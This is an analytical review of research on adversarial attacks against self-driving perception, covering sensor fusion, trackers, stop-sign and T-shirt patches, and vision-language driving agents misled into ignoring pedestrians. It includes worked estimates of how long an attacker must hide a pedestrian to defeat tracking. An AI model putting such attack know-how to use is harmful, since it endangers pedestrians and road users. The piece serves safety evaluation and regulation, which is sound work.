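Noise added to a camera image doesn't change what a lidar measures, so the lidar still returns a cluster of points where the pedestrian stands. Whether this helps depends on when the system combines the sensor data. In decision-level fusion, each sensor produces its own list of objects and the software merges the lists, so it can keep any object on the lidar's list. In feature-level fusion, a network mixes the internal features of both sensors before it detects anything, so a disturbance in the camera features can affect the final result.

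In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) computed patches against six detectors that combine camera and lidar data early, and left the lidar data untouched. A patch on the target object lowered its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. Two of the networks were also vulnerable to a patch on the road or another background surface, which cut their average precision from 82.4% to 35.3% and hid nearby pedestrians. Others were affected only by changes to the object itself. A poster beside the road would therefore threaten some fusion designs much more than others.

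Radar may do even less to correct a camera error. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) corrupted one sensor at a time in five published systems. Strong motion blur in the camera lowered the average precision of one detector, CRN, from 47.3% to 35.4%. Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered it only from 57.5% to 55.9% (the two tests had different baselines). They explain that such detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image first and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If the detector finds no pedestrian in the image, it may discard the radar echo from that pedestrian. The camera attacks used blur and lens distortion rather than optimised noise, so the study measures how much the detectors depend on the camera, not how well a precise attack would work.

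An attacker can also fool both sensors with one object. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) altered the shape of a traffic cone so that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, would not detect it with either camera or lidar. In a simulator, the car hit this cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. When the team 3D-printed an adversarial object and drove past it with a real lidar, the detector missed it in 107 of 108 frames. The attack required full knowledge of the fusion software and control over the object's shape. An attacker who only changes camera pixels can't change how a pedestrian appears in the lidar data.

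A separate emergency brake might still stop the car. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which the emergency brakes of popular cars failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time, so these brakes are only a partial safeguard even without an attack.

### How long must the pedestrian stay hidden?

Cars don't react to every detection. A tracker links detections from one frame to the next, starts a track when an object appears in several frames in a row, and deletes the track when the object has been missing for long enough. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* that Apollo's tracker is set to start a track after four consecutive detections and end it after six consecutive misses. Another system they tested ends a track only after 40 misses.

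Consider a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, that can brake at 6 m/s². Its braking distance is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{13.9^2}{2\times6}\approx16\ \text{m}$$

Suppose the camera would normally recognise a pedestrian 40 m away. The attacker has to keep the person hidden while the car covers the 24 m from there to the last point where it could brake in time. This takes 1.7 seconds, or 34 frames at 20 frames a second. The table gives the same calculation for other speeds and for gentler braking. The calculations leave out delays in the software and the brakes. These delays would help the attacker.

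| Speed | Braking | Braking distance | Time to stay hidden | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6 m/s² | 5.8 m | 4.1 s | 82 |
| 50 km/h | 6 m/s² | 16.1 m | 1.7 s | 34 |
| 50 km/h | 3.4 m/s² | 28.4 m | 0.8 s | 17 |
| 70 km/h | 6 m/s² | 31.5 m | 0.4 s | 9 |

The faster the car is travelling, the less time the attack needs to last. But late detection still reduces the impact speed. If the car at 50 km/h starts to brake hard 10 m from the pedestrian, it hits them at about 31 km/h.

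The attack doesn't have to succeed in all 34 frames, because a tracker with Apollo's settings ignores isolated detections to protect passengers from false alarms. If the attack hides the pedestrian in a random half of the frames, there is a 31% chance that four detections in a row never occur. The chance rises to 83% if the attack hides the pedestrian in 70% of frames, and to above 99% if it does so in 90%.

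However, real attacks usually work at some distances and fail at others, rather than failing at random. The car travels less than 3 m during four consecutive frames in which the pedestrian is visible in the segmentation. An attack with a high average success rate can therefore fail completely because it doesn't work over one short stretch.

A pedestrian the vehicle is already tracking is harder to remove. With Apollo's settings, the attacker must cause six misses in a row, which takes 0.3 seconds, and then prevent a new track from starting. If the tracker deletes a track only after 40 misses, deletion takes two seconds, which is longer than the 1.7 seconds available in the example. Tracking doesn't protect someone who steps out from behind a parked van, because the vehicle has not started tracking them yet.

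These figures can't be combined directly with the hiding rates for segmentation, which count pixels and not consecutive frames.

### Stop signs and T-shirts in a simulator

Wang, Luo and colleagues printed altered stop signs, filmed them at distances from 45 m down to 4 m, and recorded how often each of four object detectors missed them. They then deleted stop-sign detections at those rates in a simulator and let the rest of the driving pipeline (the tracker, planner and controller) drive the car.

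Five attacks published by other researchers hid the signs in 5% to 71% of cases, averaged over distance, but none made the car pass the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph. One attack, for example, failed because it worked mostly at longer distances, where missing the sign did no harm. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to stop, and between 15 and 20 m the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames.

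Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for distance. An object's width in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so an approaching car records many frames in which a sign is small and few in which it is large. At constant speed, the number of frames at width $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$, so a width of 50 pixels occurs four times as often as one of 100. Earlier attacks gave all widths equal weight in training. The new attacks weighted widths by how often they occur and left out distances from which the car could no longer stop. This raised the share of runs with a violation from zero to about 70%.

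Even the original attack was dangerous for pedestrians. It used a pattern on a T-shirt, and the researchers tested this pattern digitally on real video. Each cell shows the collision rate over ten runs, first with the original pattern and then with the redesigned one.

| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 20% → 50% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 70% |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 100% → 100% | 50% → 100% | 10% → 80% |
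| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 100% → 100% | 80% → 100% | 60% → 90% |

The collision rate can be higher than the share of frames in which the pedestrian is hidden. At 35 mph the car needs about 20 m to stop, and from 25 m to 20 m away, the original shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv5 in 37% of frames. The car crosses those 5 m in about six frames. At a detection rate of 63%, the chance of four detections in a row among six frames is 27%, which would explain why 60% of the runs ended in a collision.

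These are the strongest published results for a missing pedestrian, but they provide little evidence about current cars. The detectors date from 2016 to 2020, the attackers had access to the detectors' weights, and the simulated car had no lidar. Random deletion at a measured rate also makes each frame's outcome independent of the previous one. The evidence for segmentation is indirect because hiding a person from a detector is easier than hiding one from a segmentation model.

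### Rules that overrule the network

A closed-loop test, in which the car's actions determine what its cameras see next, can reveal corrections that a test on single images misses. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed patches on roads in the CARLA simulator and attacked three camera-based driving agents whose weights they had. All three stopped unnecessarily when they reached the patch. The team had turned off lighting effects on the patch, which made the attack somewhat easier than it would be outdoors.

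Attempts to steer the car out of its lane failed. The patches changed the path the neural network predicted, but the agents TCP and NEAT follow the GPS route when the predicted path differs too much from it. When the researchers disabled this rule in TCP, the car left its lane. NEAT still kept to its lane, probably because its steering controller smoothed out the false command.

The GPS rule corrects steering because it uses independent information about where the road goes. That information doesn't include who is standing on the road, so the rule could not correct a missing pedestrian. Wong and colleagues didn't test removing a pedestrian as an attack goal.

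An object perceived in the wrong place can be as dangerous as a missing one. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), an attacker falsified the lidar data that connected vehicles share, so that a stopped car blocking the lane appeared to be beside the lane. The victim vehicle braked late in four of ten closed-loop runs. In the worst run, it was still going 22 km/h a tenth of a second before the expected impact. The attack didn't involve cameras or segmentation, but it shows that a small position error can delay braking. The researchers' own consistency check detected the attack in all 22 runs.

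### Tests on commercial cars

The largest test on production vehicles concerned traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues drove four popular cars from 2023 and 2024 past altered stop and speed-limit signs. They computed the altered patterns on public object detectors because they had no access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two hid a stop sign from the same car every time. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on detectors not used to compute the patterns.

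The researchers suggest that memory is a major reason for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. An attacker must therefore hide a real sign from such a car at every moment when the camera could recognise it, but needs the car to detect a false sign only once.

Memory can't be the whole explanation. The only car the attacks fooled did remember signs, and the one car without this memory resisted every attack. Poor transfer from public detectors to the cars' own networks seems at least as likely a cause. That would also fit *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which reported consistent success against one commercial car, because an attack that works on one network can fail on another.

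A car can't protect pedestrians with this kind of memory, because a person seen a minute ago may have moved, unlike a stop sign. The tests also took place at 5 mph in sunshine and measured whether the car's display showed the sign, not whether the car braked. They are therefore weak evidence about pedestrians, though they are good evidence that laboratory success rates don't predict success on an unknown car.

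### Networks that drive directly from images

End-to-end planners turn camera images into a path, without necessarily passing a list of objects to a separate planner. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch doubled the collision rate of two such planners, DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Dense, from 16.7% to 33.3% on one recorded drive, while a random pattern had no effect. These percentages could come from just 12 test scenes, with collisions rising from two to four. Across all recorded drives, GTRS-Dense's collision rate with the patch was at most 3.7%, so the average danger is much lower than on that one drive.

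Wang, Song and colleagues created false road edges for a mapping network. These also affected VAD, an end-to-end planner whose weights they hadn't used. Their attempts to add boundaries moved VAD's planned path by about 0.45 m on average. They attribute part of VAD's resistance to its use of several frames, which weakens the effect of changing only one.

The most alarming pedestrian results come from driving systems built on vision-language models, which describe a scene in words and recommend an action. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) put a one-square-metre patch on a simulated bus shelter beside a crosswalk. They optimised it using about 6,000 queries, without access to weights. The table gives the share of frames in which each system mentioned the pedestrian and the share in which, with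 the patch present, it recommended driving on.

| System | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, patch | Unsafe recommendation, patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 92.3% | 21.2% | 73.1% |
| OmniDrive | 89.7% | 34.8% | 71.8% |
| LeapVAD | 94.6% | 48.2% | 68.4% |

LeapVAD named the pedestrian in almost half of the frames but recommended braking or waiting in less than a third, so mentioning a pedestrian doesn't guarantee a safe action. The errors lasted for six to eight frames at half-second intervals. At 30 km/h, a car would cover most of a 30 m approach in that time, so a tracker that waits a few frames would not help. But the study counted recommendations, not collisions, and a separate emergency brake could have overridden the unsafe recommendations.

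*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) measured how the car moved. Simulated pedestrians wore shirts with a flower pattern optimised to resemble a stop sign to a detector. SimLingo, a driving agent built on a language model, never stopped for one such pedestrian, although it reported almost twice as many stop signs as it did for a person standing still in a plain shirt. When two pedestrians each wore half of the pattern and walked along with the car, it stopped in five of ten runs. It also stopped in three of ten runs when the shirts showed an ordinary picture of the flower, and in one of ten when they were plain. Ten runs are too few to attribute the difference between five and three to the attack. The car never stopped for standing pedestrians, which is better evidence that an error has to last to make the car stop.

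Other recent patches were not tested for their effect on driving. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to make general-purpose multimodal models describe a false stop sign in single driving images. They succeeded between 14.5% and 40.3% of the time on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both since superseded. Shekhar and colleagues warn that false fences or sidewalks in a segmentation map could cause emergency braking, but they tested only the effect on the map.

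### Do component tests overstate the danger?

The best argument that the vehicle would still brake is that an attack must meet several conditions. The pattern must work on an unknown network, at distances where the car can still stop, for long enough to defeat the tracker, and against every sensor that could trigger the brakes. Published scores usually measure only whether the pattern fools the network, often when the attacker has access to its weights. If this argument is right, we would expect results like the stop signs that detectors missed but that never caused a violation, and the 28 failures on commercial cars. The argument is convincing for a printed patch against segmentation, which barely erases pedestrians even in digital tests.

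The opposing argument is that these conditions are not independent. A camera-only car has no lidar data to check a false image against, and an end-to-end network may have no second list of objects to compare. Different detectors can also share a weakness. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch on two detectors and lowered the average precision of a third, SSD, to 32.1% on general photographs, compared with 56.9% for a plain grey patch. Adding sensors doesn't always solve the problem. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes a single 3D object that degrades both camera-only and camera-lidar detectors, and the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an earlier object aimed at camera, lidar and radar together.

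Tracking also offers little protection against an attacker who controls the camera feed. The attacker can add universal noise to every frame from the moment the pedestrian comes into view, so keeping the pedestrian hidden across frames is no longer difficult. A lidar that can trigger the brakes by itself would still help, but a radar that only confirms the camera's detections would not.

Component tests therefore overstate the danger from printed patterns on unfamiliar cars, but they may reasonably estimate the danger to a camera-only system if the attacker can alter its video. A useful test would feed the 2017 pedestrian noise into a complete driving system and measure whether it brakes, first with the camera alone and then with each additional sensor.

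### What the rules ask about deliberate manipulation

UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, assess the risks to each vehicle type and test their protections. Its list of example threats includes interference with sensors but doesn't name images designed to mislead a neural network. The regulation clearly covers altering the video inside the car. Whether it covers a poster beside the road is less clear, because the attacker never touches the vehicle's electronics, and depends largely on how the manufacturer and the approval authority define the risk.

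ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, covers dangerous behaviour caused by insufficient or faulty AI outputs. If faint noise makes a network miss a pedestrian, its output is insufficient in this sense. The specification is voluntary, and carmakers have a separate standard for deliberate attacks, ISO/SAE 21434.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the most explicit. It requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". But under the Act as adopted in 2024, this article doesn't apply directly to AI safety components covered by EU vehicle-approval law. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules under that law. None of the three texts prescribes a test of whether a vehicle still brakes for a pedestrian when its perception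 system is attacked.
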